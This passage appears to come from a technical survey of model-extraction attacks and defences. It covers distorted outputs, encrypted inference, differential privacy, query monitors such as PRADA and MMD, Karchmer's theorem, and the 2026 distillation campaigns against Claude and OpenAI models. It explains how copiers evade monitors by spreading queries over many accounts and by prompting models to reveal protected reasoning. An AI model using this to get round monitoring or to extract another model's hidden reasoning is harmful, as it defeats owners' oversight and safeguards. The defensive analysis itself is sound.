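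$$\mathrm{PL}_n(M)=\inf_{Q,T}\ \sup_{f^*}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\ell\big(f^*,\hat f_n\big)\right].$$

The copier chooses queries using a strategy $Q$, learns using a method $T$, and has a copy $\hat f_n$ after $n$ queries. An owner wants a high privacy level with little loss of utility.

The next table shows how the privacy level depends on $n$ and on the utility loss $U$, up to constant factors. In the middle column the target is a polynomial and the copier fits polynomials. In the last column the target is a linear classifier that returns only labels, and $U$ is the share of wrong labels.

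| Defence | Polynomial | Linear classifier |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 once $n$ is large enough | $1/n$ |
| Independent random errors | $U/n$ | $1/n$, if $U$ stays below one half |
| The same shift in every response | $U$ | $U$ |
| Order Disguise | More than $U$ | Doesn't apply |

If the owner adds independent errors to the predictions, honest users lose $U$, but the copier can average the errors out and keep improving the copy. A constant shift doesn't average out, so the copier learns the target plus the shift, but that is as good as the model honest users get. Ullah and Khojasteh (2026), in *ADS-C*, argue that a defence is no better than deploying a worse model if it lowers the owner's accuracy as much as the copier's, as a constant shift does.

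Order Disguise passes it by exploiting the copier's method. It adds an error that looks like a polynomial of higher degree than the true one. The copier's procedure for choosing the degree then picks one that is too high, and the resulting curve fits the responses but predicts badly. If the inputs follow a bell curve, the copy's error can exceed the utility loss by a factor that grows like $(\ln n)^2$. For this to work, the owner has to know that the copier is fitting polynomials and see the whole batch of queries before responding to any.

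Wang and colleagues also tested the theory on a hate-speech detector trained on about 160,000 labelled comments. Labelling those comments at one cent each would have cost over $1,000. Without a defence, a copier who paid one cent per query reached 90% of the detector's performance for $10, or for about $50 with comments from a different data set. Shuffling some responses at random made little difference. A defence called Misleading Shift, which finds the class that most of the client's queries fall into and raises that class's score by the same amount in every response, worked much better. The copies then put nearly every comment in the same class.

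A copier with a little knowledge of its own could probably undo this shift. In the two-feature model, a shift of 1 changes the three responses to 0.731, 0.881 and 0.5. Solving the equations still gives the correct weights, 1 and $-1$, and only the bias is wrong, at 1 instead of 0. The copier could find the error by checking a few applicants whose correct decisions it already knew. An honest client with a similar batch of comments would receive the same skewed scores.

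### Deploying a model that is harder to imitate

Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *MISLEADER*, leave the responses alone and replace the model behind them. The replacement $d$ should agree with the original $f$ on normal inputs and be hard for a copy $s$ to imitate:

$$\min_d \max_s \left[\mathbb{E}_{x\sim P}\,\mathcal{L}\big(f(x),d(x)\big)-\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\tilde P}\,\mathcal{L}\big(s(x),d(x)\big)\right].$$

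$P$ is the distribution of normal images, $\tilde P$ is the distribution of cropped, distorted and recoloured versions of them, $\mathcal{L}$ measures disagreement, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two aims. Training alternates between teaching a simulated copy to imitate $d$ on altered images and teaching $d$ to match $f$ on normal images while disagreeing with the simulated copy on altered ones. The owner trains three networks of different designs this way and returns the average of their probabilities. Copies are best when they have the same design as the model they imitate, and no single design matches all three.

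On small images in ten classes, a copier who made up its own inputs and used the probabilities reached 87.4% accuracy when copying the original and 40.7% when copying the replacement. For a copier who queried real images, accuracy dropped from 85.4% to 54.9%. Accuracy for honest users rose from 94.9% to 95.5%, a common effect of averaging several networks. The owner has to train and run three networks instead of one.

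These numbers somewhat overstate how well the defence works. A copier who used only the labels still reached 71.0%, compared with 84.7% before, so a sensible copier would ignore the probabilities. Cheng and colleagues leave the study of copiers who adapt to the defence for future work.

*ADS-C*, from July 2026, has the same weakness by design. For each query, the service uses a small stand-in for the copier's model to estimate which changes to the probabilities would most harm a copy. It then applies as much of this change as it can without altering the top label, so its labels stay as accurate as before. Copies trained on the probabilities lost between 13 and 30 percentage points of accuracy on three sets of images. A copier who used only the labels lost nothing, and on two of the image sets its copies were 17 and 30 points more accurate than copies trained on the distorted probabilities.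 The method removes whatever advantage a copier gets from probabilities, but it also distorts them for honest users who wanted them.

### Encrypted queries and encrypted answers

With *fully homomorphic encryption*, a computer can add and multiply encrypted numbers without decrypting them. In the usual arrangement, which *FHEON* (2025) follows, the server holds the model's weights unencrypted, the client encrypts its input, and only the client has the key. To score the input $(3,1)$, the server multiplies the encrypted 3 by 1 and the encrypted 1 by $-1$, adds the results, and sends back an encrypted 2. The client decrypts this logit and converts it into the probability 0.881, and the server learns neither the input nor the prediction.

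Encrypting the queries protects the client's data, and the client still receives exact answers. *Fully Homomorphic Encryption for Statistical Modeling* (2026) gives the example of a hospital that sends encrypted patient data to a diagnostic laboratory with its own risk model. If the model is linear in four biomarkers, the hospital can recover the four coefficients and the constant with five queries. The paper notes that encryption "does not impede this extraction."

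Encryption also keeps the owner from noticing suspicious queries. Monitoring for suspicious patterns, giving misleading responses to unusual inputs, and making suspicious clients do extra computation all require reading the queries. *HE-OFT* points out that none of these defenses work when the server sees only ciphertext. ModelGuard-S wouldn't work as it stands either, because it has to compare each prediction with its list.

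The owner can still count queries and limit what the encrypted computation returns. The protected part of the model in *HE-OFT* is a linear layer on top of 768 features that the client computes itself. A client can copy this layer with 769 queries if the service returns logits, but needs between 12,000 and 200,000 if it returns only labels, so a cap on queries has some effect in that case.

Some encrypted services are easier to copy than ordinary ones. Non-linear steps are slow under homomorphic encryption, so *hybrid* protocols have the client and server compute them jointly. A dishonest client can then tamper with intermediate values. In *SEEK*, Chen and Fan (2022) used this to extract each layer of an image classifier separately, from a service that returned only labels. They needed fewer than 50 queries for each of the classifier's 11.7 million parameters, or about 500 million in total,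 and the average error was below 0.03%. *Shuffling is Not Enough* (2026) attacks hybrid services that rely on shuffling to keep the model confidential. Its attack needed only 5,712 queries for a network with 270,000 parameters, whereas an earlier attack on ordinary services needed between about 370,000 and 3 million queries for networks with at most 100,000 parameters.

### Differential privacy protects the training records

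A model can reveal facts about the people in its training data, and *differential privacy* limits this. Suppose $S$ and $S'$ are two data sets that differ in one record, and $M$ is a randomised procedure that turns a data set into a published result, such as a trained model. The procedure is $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-differentially private if, for all such pairs and every set $E$ of possible results,

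$$\Pr[M(S)\in E]\leq e^{\varepsilon}\cdot\Pr[M(S')\in E]+\delta.$$

With $\varepsilon=0.1$, an outcome that has a 50% chance without one applicant's record has at most a 55.3% chance with it, plus the tiny $\delta$. Being in the data therefore adds little risk for the applicant. The guarantee doesn't hide patterns that many records share, such as the bank's lending rule.

Differential privacy does not help an owner keep its model secret. Suppose the bank trains its two-feature model with differential privacy and gets the weights 1 and $-1$. The randomness was added during training, and the finished model always gives the same response to the same query, so three queries still recover it. The bank could publish the weights without breaking the guarantee, because the guarantee covers everything computed from the trained model. For the same reason, a copy made from the model's responses protects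 the applicants' privacy as well as the original does. In *Privacy*, their notes on an MIT lecture, Ozer and Yun (2026) present differential privacy as a defence against attacks on the training data and treat model stealing separately. They note that copying is inevitable with unlimited queries, because the model is learnable.

In *private prediction*, the owner never releases a model and makes only the stream of predictions differentially private. *Private Prediction via Shrinkage* (Yan, 2026) builds on a common method in which the owner divides its records into many blocks and trains one classifier on each. For every query, the classifiers vote, and the owner adds noise to the count. One person's record can change only one vote. When the vote is lopsided, the noise easily hides that change, so only close votes use up much of the privacy budget.

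The difficulty is that a long series of queries may produce many close votes. By the standard analysis, the number of training records has to grow like $\sqrt{T}$ for $T$ queries. Yan's method settles each close vote with a coin toss and drops every hypothesis that disagrees with the result. Each toss has an even chance of eliminating at least half of the label sequences still possible for the $T$ queries, so close votes soon stop occurring. For queries that someone fixes in advance, the number of records needed is, up to smaller factors,

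$$\mathrm{VC}(C)^{3.5}\,\log^{3.5}T.$$

$\mathrm{VC}(C)$ measures how rich the hypothesis class $C$ is by the size of the largest set of inputs that its functions can label in every possible way. Going from a million queries to a trillion multiplies $\sqrt{T}$ by 1,000 but $\log^{3.5}T$ by only about 11. Yan has a comparable result for clients who choose each query based on earlier responses, but only for linear classifiers.

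This too leaves the model open to copying, because the definition requires the predictor to be wrong on at most a fraction $\alpha$ of typical inputs in every round. A copier who sends enough random inputs and picks the function in $C$ that best fits the responses will be wrong on little more than $2\alpha$ of inputs. A more accurate predictor allows a better copy, and Yan's method is designed to answer far more queries than a copier needs.

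### Comparison with hiding the hypothesis class

Hypothesis-hiding protects a further secret, the class a learner is searching. The table compares it with the three kinds of protection for predictions.

| Protection | Whose secret | From whom | What the observer sees | Kind of guarantee | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rounding or distorting outputs | The owner's model | Clients | Their own queries and the altered responses | Mostly experimental, with theorems for certain copiers | Less useful probabilities or wrong answers |
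| Encrypted inference | The client's inputs and predictions | The server | Ciphertexts and the number of queries | Holds if the encryption is hard to break | Heavy computation, and the owner can't monitor queries |
| Differential privacy | Any single training record | Anyone who sees the model or its predictions | The whole model, or a stream of predictions | Statistical, whatever the observer's computing power | More training data or less accuracy |
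| Hypothesis-hiding | The learner's choice of class | Whoever watches or answers the queries | The queries and the true responses | Holds if LPN is hard, or unconditionally for random queries | Many more queries, or the target exposed |

A service can protect predictions even when the target's model class is public. *Gecko* (2026) describes an encrypted classifier whose server learns neither the user's input nor the prediction. Its security analysis assumes that a copier knows everything about the system, including the architecture of the protected part, except the private parameters, so the model class is public. The client receives the full class probabilities as part of the service.

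The reverse happens when a client buys the bank's decisions on 532 random applicants. The bank returns every decision unaltered and unencrypted, so nothing protects its predictions, but the random queries hide the client's hypothesis class.

Encrypted inference also hides a client's hypothesis class, except for what can be inferred from the number of queries, and it doesn't need the hundreds of millions of extra queries that masking required in the parity example. However, the model's owner has to offer the service and may not want clients it can't monitor. A drug company can't use this approach with its laboratory, because the laboratory has to know what a compound is to make it.

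## Detecting extraction by monitoring queries

An *observational defence* uses a client's queries to judge whether that client is extracting the model, without altering the model's responses. The model owner can then refuse, slow down or surcharge any client it judges to be a copier.

### What the early monitors measured

Juuti, Szyller and colleagues (2018) proposed an early monitor, *PRADA*, that measures how far apart a client's queries are. Distances between random points in a bounded space nearly follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, and the researchers expected distances between honest queries to do the same. Attackers at the time generated many of their queries by changing earlier ones in steps of a set size, so the same few distances kept recurring.

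PRADA compares each new query with a stored set of earlier queries that received the same label, and records the distance to the nearest one. Once it has more than 100 distances, it drops the outliers and computes the Shapiro–Wilk statistic,

$$W=\frac{\left(\sum_i a_i x_{(i)}\right)^2}{\sum_i (x_i-\bar x)^2},$$

where $x_{(i)}$ is the $i$-th smallest distance, $\bar x$ is the mean, and the constants $a_i$ come from the spacing expected in a sorted normal sample. $W$ is close to 1 when the distances fit a bell curve. PRADA raises an alarm when $W$ falls below a threshold.

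For a model that reads handwritten digits, PRADA gave no false alarms at a threshold of 0.96 and caught three kinds of copier after 120, 130 and 5,560 queries. For a model that reads traffic signs, the threshold that gave no false alarms, 0.87, missed one of four copiers. A threshold of 0.94 caught it, but also caused many false alarms for a simulated car that kept photographing the same sign as it approached. Juuti and colleagues concluded that PRADA might not be reliable enough to deploy everywhere. It also starts too late to protect simple models, since Tramèr and colleagues needed 41 queries on average to copy logistic regressions.

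A monitor can instead estimate how much a client has learned. In the method of Kesarwani, Mukhoty and colleagues (2017), in *Model Extraction Warning in MLaaS Paradigm*, the monitor grows its own decision tree from the client's queries and responses. It then checks how well this tree sorts a validation set, a sample of applicants with known decisions. The measure is *entropy*, which is 1 bit for a group that is half accepted and half rejected, and 0 for a group with only one kind of decision. If the tree $T$ divides the validation set $S$ into groups $S_l$, one for each leaf, its *information gain* is

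$$IG(S,T)=\mathrm{Entropy}(S)-\sum_l \frac{|S_l|}{|S|}\,\mathrm{Entropy}(S_l).$$

The client's *extraction status* is this gain as a percentage of the gain from the owner's tree.

Suppose the validation set has 50 accepted and 50 rejected applicants, and the bank's tree separates them perfectly, for a gain of 1 bit. The client's tree puts 45 accepted and 5 rejected applicants in one leaf and the other 50 in a second leaf. Each leaf has an entropy of 0.469 bits, so the gain is 0.531 bits and the extraction status is 53%. But this tree already agrees with the bank's on 90% of applicants, so the bank would need to set its alarm well below 53% to stop such a copy.

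The monitor can also pool the queries of several clients to look for collusion. Checking every group of five among 1,000 clients would require building about 8 trillion trees. Kesarwani and colleagues instead build the group one client at a time, always adding the client whose queries raise the gain most, which requires about 5,000 trees.

A client can reach a high extraction status without trying to copy the model. For example, a loan broker who submits 532 ordinary applications has enough data to learn the bank's 20-attribute rule to within 5%, and the monitor would detect this. Kesarwani and colleagues suggest that owners could set prices by extraction status, which would charge clients for what they could have learned, whether or not they intended to copy the model.

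### Charging for privacy cost

In *Increasing the Cost of Model Extraction with Calibrated Proof of Work*, Dziedzic, Lu and colleagues (2022) designed a defense that requires a client's computer to solve a puzzle before the client can read a prediction. The puzzles get harder, and so take more computing time, as the client's queries reveal more about the model.

The owner measures how much a query reveals by a noisy vote among models trained on separate parts of its data, as in private prediction. The closer the vote, the higher the query's *privacy cost*. The cost depends on the probability that the noise changes the winning label, for which Dziedzic and colleagues use

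$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_{i\neq i^*}\operatorname{erfc}\left(\frac{n_{i^*}-n_i}{2\sigma}\right).$$

Here $n_{i^*}$ is the winning label's vote count, $n_i$ is the count for another label, $\sigma$ is the size of the noise, and erfc is the complementary error function, which falls quickly towards zero as its input grows. With 100 models and $\sigma=10$, the probability is about one in ten billion for a 95–5 vote and 24% for a 55–45 vote. Copiers' queries tend to fall where the models disagree, either near the decision boundary or far from normal data.

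To solve the puzzle, the client's computer must find a string that, when added to the server's text and hashed, gives an output starting with $k$ zero bits. This takes about $2^k$ attempts, so each additional zero doubles the work, but the server can check the solution in one step. In tests on four data sets and eight kinds of attack, the privacy loss rose up to seven times faster for attackers than for honest clients. The puzzles at most doubled the time honest clients spent and made copying up to 100 times slower.

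The scheme gives the two-feature model little protection, because copying that model requires solving only three puzzles. It also depends on identifying which queries come from the same client, and it was tested on the assumption that honest clients send random inputs of the kind the model was built for. A copier who sends such inputs gets puzzles no harder than an honest client's.

### When copiers send ordinary queries

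A copier's queries often look like a customer's, but PRADA and the proof-of-work scheme both rely on a difference between them. Jagielski and colleagues' copier, for example, sent a house-number reader 250 queries, all ordinary photographs of house numbers. Dziedzic and colleagues noted that PRADA doesn't work against copiers who use only natural data. *D-ADD* (2025), which proposes a different defence, reports the same weakness for copiers who query an image classifier with ordinary pictures from another data set. In his slides *Meta concerns in MLSecPriv* (2025), Asokan, one of PRADA's designers, covers attempts to prevent, slow or detect extraction and writes that "current solutions are not effective".

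Newer monitors analyze the meaning of queries to language models. Liu, Guo and Dong (2026), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, turn each query into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then compare a window of 1,500 incoming queries with a set of past honest queries. They use *maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD), which adds the average similarity within each group and subtracts twice the average similarity between the groups. MMD is near zero if both groups come from the same distribution. The owner sets the alarm threshold using only honest traffic, and so needs no examples of extraction.

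They compared MMD with versions of PRADA and SEAT that they had adapted to the same task. SEAT is an older monitor that looks for unusually similar pairs of queries. The columns on the right give the share of windows each monitor flagged when the copier sent 5%, 10%, 25% or all of the queries.

| Monitor | False alarms | 5% | 10% | 25% | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMD | 0.3% | 59.0% | 93.7% | 100% | 100% |
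| SEAT | 13.6% | 31.7% | 64.5% | 93.2% | 100% |
| PRADA | 7.3% | 18.9% | 25.4% | 58.2% | 77.8% |

The copiers' queries in these tests were medical questions, reading-comprehension prompts and text derived from Wikipedia, while the honest queries came from other sources, such as film reviews and news. MMD was probably detecting, in part, a change of subject. Three of the four copies that Tramèr and colleagues made on live services took no more than 1,500 queries, so a monitor that watched one client at a time with a window of that length could have raised the alarm only after those copies were finished.

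Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?*, tested the same three monitors on batches of 50 queries. When the copier generated its own questions from templates and follow-ups, MMD and SEAT caught every batch and PRADA caught none. When the copier drew on a fixed pool, 80% of which came from real users' chatbot conversations, MMD caught none of the 20 batches, and PRADA and SEAT caught one each. Both kinds of batch were the same size, so the difference must come from the queries.

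The false-alarm rates in that test mean little because it included only four honest batches. A monitor that raises no false alarms on four honest batches could still have a false-alarm rate as high as 53%, at 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 independent honest batches without a false alarm.

### A hundred copiers among a million clients

False alarms matter so much because copiers are rare. Suppose a service has a million clients, of whom 100 are copiers. Its monitor catches 99% of copiers and wrongly flags 0.1% of honest clients, which would be better than any monitor in the table. It flags 99 copiers and about 1,000 honest clients, so the share of flagged clients who are copiers is

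$$\frac{100\times 0.99}{100\times 0.99+999{,}900\times 0.001}\approx 9\%.$$

If the service closed all of the roughly 1,100 flagged accounts, it would lose ten honest customers for every copier it stopped. The false-alarm rate would have to be 0.01% for even half of the flagged clients to be copiers.

At MMD's measured rates, the service would flag 100 copiers and 3,000 honest clients, so about 3% of the flagged clients would be copiers. At PRADA's rates, it would flag 78 copiers and 73,000 honest clients. These figures assume the monitor checks each client once. The rates in the table are per window, so an honest client who sends ten windows of queries has about a 3% chance of setting off MMD at least once, if the windows are independent.

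### Copying from many accounts

A copier can also divide its queries among many accounts. Khilar (2026) studied this in *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, using records of real chatbot conversations. In the simulated campaigns, one copier controlled 50 accounts, each sending about as many queries as a typical user. Monitors that examined one account at a time caught at most 1% of these campaigns.

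Khilar's own monitors look for groups of accounts whose queries are unusual in the same way. Khilar developed them on data from one set of weeks, then tested them once on 17 later weeks. The main monitors caught between 86% and 100% of campaigns that sent questions from a data set of maths problems, with a false alarm rate of about 2%. They caught none of the campaigns that sent random prompts from real users.

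Honest users may also coordinate their queries, as when a class asks about the same homework or a company sends similar prompts from several accounts. In Khilar's experiments, a customer who ran a standard maths test on the model from ten accounts set off the three main detectors in 87%, 97% and 100% of cases, almost exactly the rates for real extraction. The detectors had detected a coordinated change of topic, which isn't necessarily extraction.

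A short calculation shows how much this limits detection. Suppose that in a fraction $\pi$ of weeks some honest group sends queries with the same distribution as a copier's, independently of other traffic. A monitor that catches the copier with probability $\beta$ will also flag the honest group with probability $\beta$, so its false-alarm rate $\alpha$ is at least $\pi\beta$. Therefore

$$\beta\leq\frac{\alpha}{\pi}.$$

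If such a group appears in one week out of ten and the owner tolerates false alarms in 1% of weeks, no monitor can catch the copier more than 10% of the time.

Khilar's successful tests were also easier than monitoring a real service would be. The copier's accounts made up 14% to 50% of those under observation, whereas 50 accounts on a service with 100,000 would be 0.05%. At shares of 2.5% or less, Khilar found no monitor that both caught campaigns reliably and kept false alarms low.

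In one experiment, evading the monitors made the collected data less useful for training. Khilar trained a small language model on what each campaign would have collected. Data from the campaigns that no monitor caught improved the model's maths at most 42% as much as data from a campaign that the monitors could detect. This result comes from one small model and one test. Models that already had the skill and only needed to learn the answer format gained just as much from the less conspicuous campaigns.

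### Completeness and soundness

Canetti and Karchmer described the field in 2021 as a cat-and-mouse sequence of attacks and defences without rigorous guarantees for either side. Karchmer's *Theoretical Limits of Provable Security Against Model Extraction by Efficient Observational Defenses* (2023) set out what a guarantee would require. A monitor is *complete* if honest clients can use the model freely. (In covert learning, completeness instead refers to the learner's success.) It is *sound* if it catches copiers and prevents them from reconstructing the model. A useful monitor needs both properties, because letting everyone through is enough for completeness and blocking everyone is enough for soundness.

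A monitor with both properties could give provable security for some models. Suppose honest clients send random inputs from a known distribution, and the monitor serves only clients whose queries reveal no more about the model than such random examples would. A copier who got past the monitor could then learn the model from random examples. If no efficient algorithm can learn it that way, no efficient copier can succeed. The learning problem has to be hard for typical models of the kind, not just a few contrived ones, because the owner has only one model to protect.

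This argument gives the owner no assurance when learning from random examples is easy. For example, a monitor that answers an honest loan broker's queries will also answer those of a copier who behaves like the broker.

### Karchmer's theorem

Karchmer proved that monitoring can't provide provable security for small decision trees if learning parity with noise (LPN) is sub-exponentially hard. Under that assumption, no efficient observational defence for these models can be sound and also satisfy even a basic form of completeness. The theorem covers models that a decision tree of polynomial size can compute, meaning that the tree's size grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of attributes. Such models would otherwise look like good candidates for provable security, because nobody knows an efficient way to learn them from random examples, though they are easy to learn with chosen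 queries.

The proof uses covert learning, in which an efficient observer can't tell the learner's transcript from random examples. Suppose an efficient monitor serves 99% of clients who send random inputs. If it blocked covert learners noticeably more often, someone could use it to tell the two apart and thereby solve LPN, which is assumed to be hard. The monitor must therefore also serve about 99% of covert learners, who obtain a copy of the model. This holds for any efficient monitor, whatever statistic it uses.

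Knowing the model doesn't help its owner detect extraction either, because covert learning of decision trees is meant to stay private even from an observer who chose the target. But Karchmer's theorem may depend on the decoding step that seems to have a gap in the 2021 version of the covert learning algorithm.

Khilar's bound holds even for a monitor with unlimited computing power, but only if some honest clients send queries with the same distribution as the copier's. Karchmer's theorem requires only that no efficient monitor can distinguish the copier's queries from those of honest clients.

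### Which traffic the theorem covers

Canetti and Karchmer's algorithm for decision trees assumes that every combination of yes-or-no attributes is equally likely. Karchmer extended covert learning to some *product distributions*, in which each attribute has its own probability but is independent of the others. The extension works only for models that depend on few of the $n$ attributes, on the order of $\log n$. For 1,000 attributes, $\log n$ is about 10.

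Real loan applicants don't fit either description, because people with jobs are more likely to own homes. The bank could refuse a client who kept submitting implausible applications, and honest customers would hardly notice.

Real images and text look even less like random inputs. Choosing every pixel at random gives static, and choosing every word at random gives gibberish. Juuti and colleagues included random-pixel images in PRADA's honest traffic, but few paying customers would send any. An owner can block such inputs and still serve all its real clients, so the theorem doesn't rule out a complete and sound monitor for an image classifier or a chatbot.

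Such a monitor would not necessarily keep the model safe. The argument for provable security applies only to a model that is hard to learn from ordinary inputs, and copiers have trained good imitations of image classifiers on ordinary photographs. The main obstacle to protecting these classifiers is that the queries honest clients send are already enough to make a useful copy, which is a simpler problem than the one Karchmer's theorem raises.

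### Identity checks, prices and limits

Karchmer's theorem is about what a monitor can infer from queries. The model's owner also has payment details and network addresses, and can limit how many queries anyone makes.

Limits work well against covert learning because it needs so many queries. At 10,000 queries a day, the 820 million queries in the earlier parity example would take 225 years. If each query required solving a one-second puzzle, they would take 26 years of computing, though someone copying the model could divide the work among many machines. Neither measure would stop someone who needs only twenty queries, or 250. A limit protects a model only if copying it takes more queries than an honest customer needs.

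A limit per account also does little against a copier who can open thousands of accounts, so it depends on identity checks. These checks help with the base-rate problem too. Suppose an investigation of the 1,100 flagged clients clears 99% of the honest ones and 10% of the copiers. That leaves about 10 honest clients and 89 copiers, so copiers make up 90% of the remaining suspects, compared with 9% of the clients originally flagged. This assumes that the investigation uses evidence unrelated to the queries, since reviewing the same queries again would probably lead to the same mistakes.

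Evidence from outside the queries can also make monitoring more effective. When Khilar supplied 30% of a campaign's accounts, as if payment or network records had already linked them, analysis of the queries identified 96% to 100% of the campaign's accounts. The test was easier than real monitoring, because the analysis was given the size of the campaign and used thresholds chosen with the test data.

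Khilar also simulated an owner who slows down a suspected group at randomly chosen times and watches whether the group's work moves to other accounts. This caught every copier who moved the work, but an honest team with backup accounts set off the alarm 82% to 98% of the time. The test is slow, since twelve one-week periods take about three months. Khilar recommends using alarms to choose which accounts a person should review.

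## Distillation of frontier language models and the defences against it

In 2026, the makers of the leading language models reported copying campaigns that ran across thousands of accounts. The copiers used distillation, training their own models on the leading models' outputs. They had little prospect of solving for the parameters of models this large, but they didn't need the parameters to teach their own models the capabilities they wanted. In Jagielski and colleagues' terms, their goal was task accuracy rather than fidelity, so a copy that wrote working programs was a success even if the original would have written different ones.

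### Training on another model's text

The copier starts with a *student*, a model of its own that has already learned from a large amount of general text. It sends prompts to the target, the *teacher*, and saves the responses. It then adjusts the student's parameters $\theta$ to make those responses more probable. For a prompt $x$ and a response made up of the tokens $y_1,\dots,y_T$, training lowers

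$$-\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_1,\dots,y_{t-1}).$$

The student learns to predict each token of the teacher's response, so a long response usually teaches it more than a short one. Suppose the prompt is 17 × 24. If the teacher returns only 408, the student has to learn to get from the question to the answer in one step. If the teacher also writes that 17 × 20 is 340, that 17 × 4 is 68 and that these add up to 408, the student can learn three easier steps and reuse them for other multiplications.

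Frontier models, the most capable ones available, write out their reasoning before they answer. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* calls this *protected reasoning* because OpenAI withholds it from users. In *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, an article for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, the journalist 许 reports Anthropic's measurements of how much the reasoning helps a copier. A student model trained on the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, compared with 71.8% when trained on summaries of the reasoning. O’Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, reports that OpenAI found a difference in the same direction for coding and defensive security work.

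Neither article gives the student's score before distillation, so the size of the benefit is hard to judge. If Anthropic's student had started at 65%, full reasoning would have added 15.4 percentage points and summaries only 6.8. If it had started at 30%, the gains would have been 50.4 and 41.8 points, and a copier would lose little by using summaries.

A teacher can also help without providing any text for the student to imitate. In *reinforcement learning*, the student attempts a task many times, and training makes it more likely to produce attempts like those that scored well. The copier can ask the teacher to invent the tasks or to grade the attempts.

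### When distillation breaks the rules

AI companies routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones, and even harsh critics of the 2026 campaigns call the technique legitimate. Whether a company may distil someone else's model depends mostly on the contract. *How to catch a distilled model*, a 2026 article on the forum LessWrong, notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all forbid customers to train competing models on their models' outputs, but that no specific law prohibited distillation at the time of writing. Such terms forbid a firm to train a rival chatbot on a chatbot's answers, but presumably allow it to use them to train a sorter for its own email.

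The contract leaves the cases in between open to argument, and Fortune (2026) presented the dispute as partly about where standard industry practice begins. According to Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, most distillation is "rather benign". Developers use many of a model's tokens to clean and refine data they already have, and end up with a few high-quality tokens. Several companies' models can do this work, though one tends to be best.

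OpenAI uses the term *adversarial distillation* only for the systematic and unauthorized use of one model's outputs or reasoning to train, reproduce or improve another. Anthropic's complaint in February also included a breach unrelated to training. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China or to the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies, so those companies would have broken its rules whatever they did with Claude's responses.

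### Sixteen million exchanges with Claude

The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models* covers two of several complaints that came out that month. Google counted more than 100,000 requests in a single campaign against its Gemini model, and OpenAI sent the US Congress a memo accusing the Chinese company DeepSeek of copying American models.

The most detailed account is Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026). Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct over 16 million exchanges with Claude.

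| Company | Exchanges | Share of total | What it wanted from Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | 1% | Reasoning, grading of answers, inoffensive replies to politically sensitive questions |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | 21% | Tool use, coding, data analysis, computer use, vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | 79% | Coding by agents, tool use |

The accounts averaged about 670 exchanges each. Over two months, that would be eleven a day, which is hardly suspicious for a programmer. Liu, Guo and Dong's detector compares windows of 1,500 queries, so if it had watched each account separately, the average account would never have filled a window. But usage varied widely between accounts. Anthropic wrote that Moonshot used "hundreds" of accounts. If that means fewer than a thousand, Moonshot's accounts averaged more than 3,400 exchanges each, and those of the other two companies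 averaged under 600.

Anthropic recognised the campaigns by what the accounts had in common. Its example is a prompt that tells Claude to act as an expert data analyst and support its findings with complete reasoning. Anyone might send such a prompt once, but in the campaigns hundreds of coordinated accounts sent variations of it tens of thousands of times, all aimed at the same narrow skill. Khilar's monitors caught simulated campaigns that were repetitive in this way but missed those that sent real users' prompts. Anthropic's total may therefore be too low, because it includes only the campaigns Anthropic noticed.

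Anthropic attributed the campaigns using network addresses, request metadata, and in some cases reports from other companies that had seen the same actors. It traced DeepSeek's accounts to particular researchers and matched Moonshot's to the public profiles of senior staff. It detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model during that campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. The evidence is fairly specific, but outsiders can't check it because Anthropic didn't publish the underlying records. None of the three companies had responded publicly when TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* appeared.

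### The US government's accusations and China's reply

In April the White House made the same accusation. In a memo reported by ASIS International, an association of security professionals, the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, described coordinated campaigns that used tens of thousands of accounts. On 8 September three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026), issued a formal advisory. They wrote that DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax, Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI had extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's awareness.

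The agencies went further than Anthropic, calling distillation the "critical core" of these companies' development work. They inferred this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. But a large number of queries is weak evidence of how much distillation contributed to a company's models, though it does show how much effort the company put into it.

Some details of the advisory are also inconsistent. The agencies date DeepSeek's distillation for its R1 and V3 models to between late 2024 and mid-2025, but they list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the sources. Those models came out in August and September 2025, after that period and long after the original R1 was released. The agencies may have been thinking of later versions of DeepSeek's models, but then the dates are wrong. Their list for Moonshot also includes gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI released for anyone to download.

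China's Ministry of Commerce replied the next day that the accusations lacked factual and legal grounds and that distillation was a widely used, neutral technique, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*. By 18 September, China was warning of "countermeasures" if the United States tried to constrain its AI models, Martindale (2026) reported in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*.

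On 30 September OpenAI described a campaign from July that had targeted only protected reasoning. The operators had got the models to reproduce reasoning that users aren't supposed to see, without breaking OpenAI's encryption or reaching stored conversations. Johnson (2026) reports in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* that OpenAI saw 16,000 suspicious prompts from 4,000 users on 24 and 25 July. That is an average of four each, so a monitor that judged each user alone would have had almost no evidence. The number of suspicious users had reached 15,000 by 28 July, when OpenAI shut the campaign down.

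OpenAI attributed a "core cluster" of this activity to people working on behalf of Moonshot, and said it didn't know whether the rest was connected. It cited no technical evidence and told Johnson that, for security reasons, it would share nothing more. Johnson asked Moonshot for comment, but his article contains no reply.

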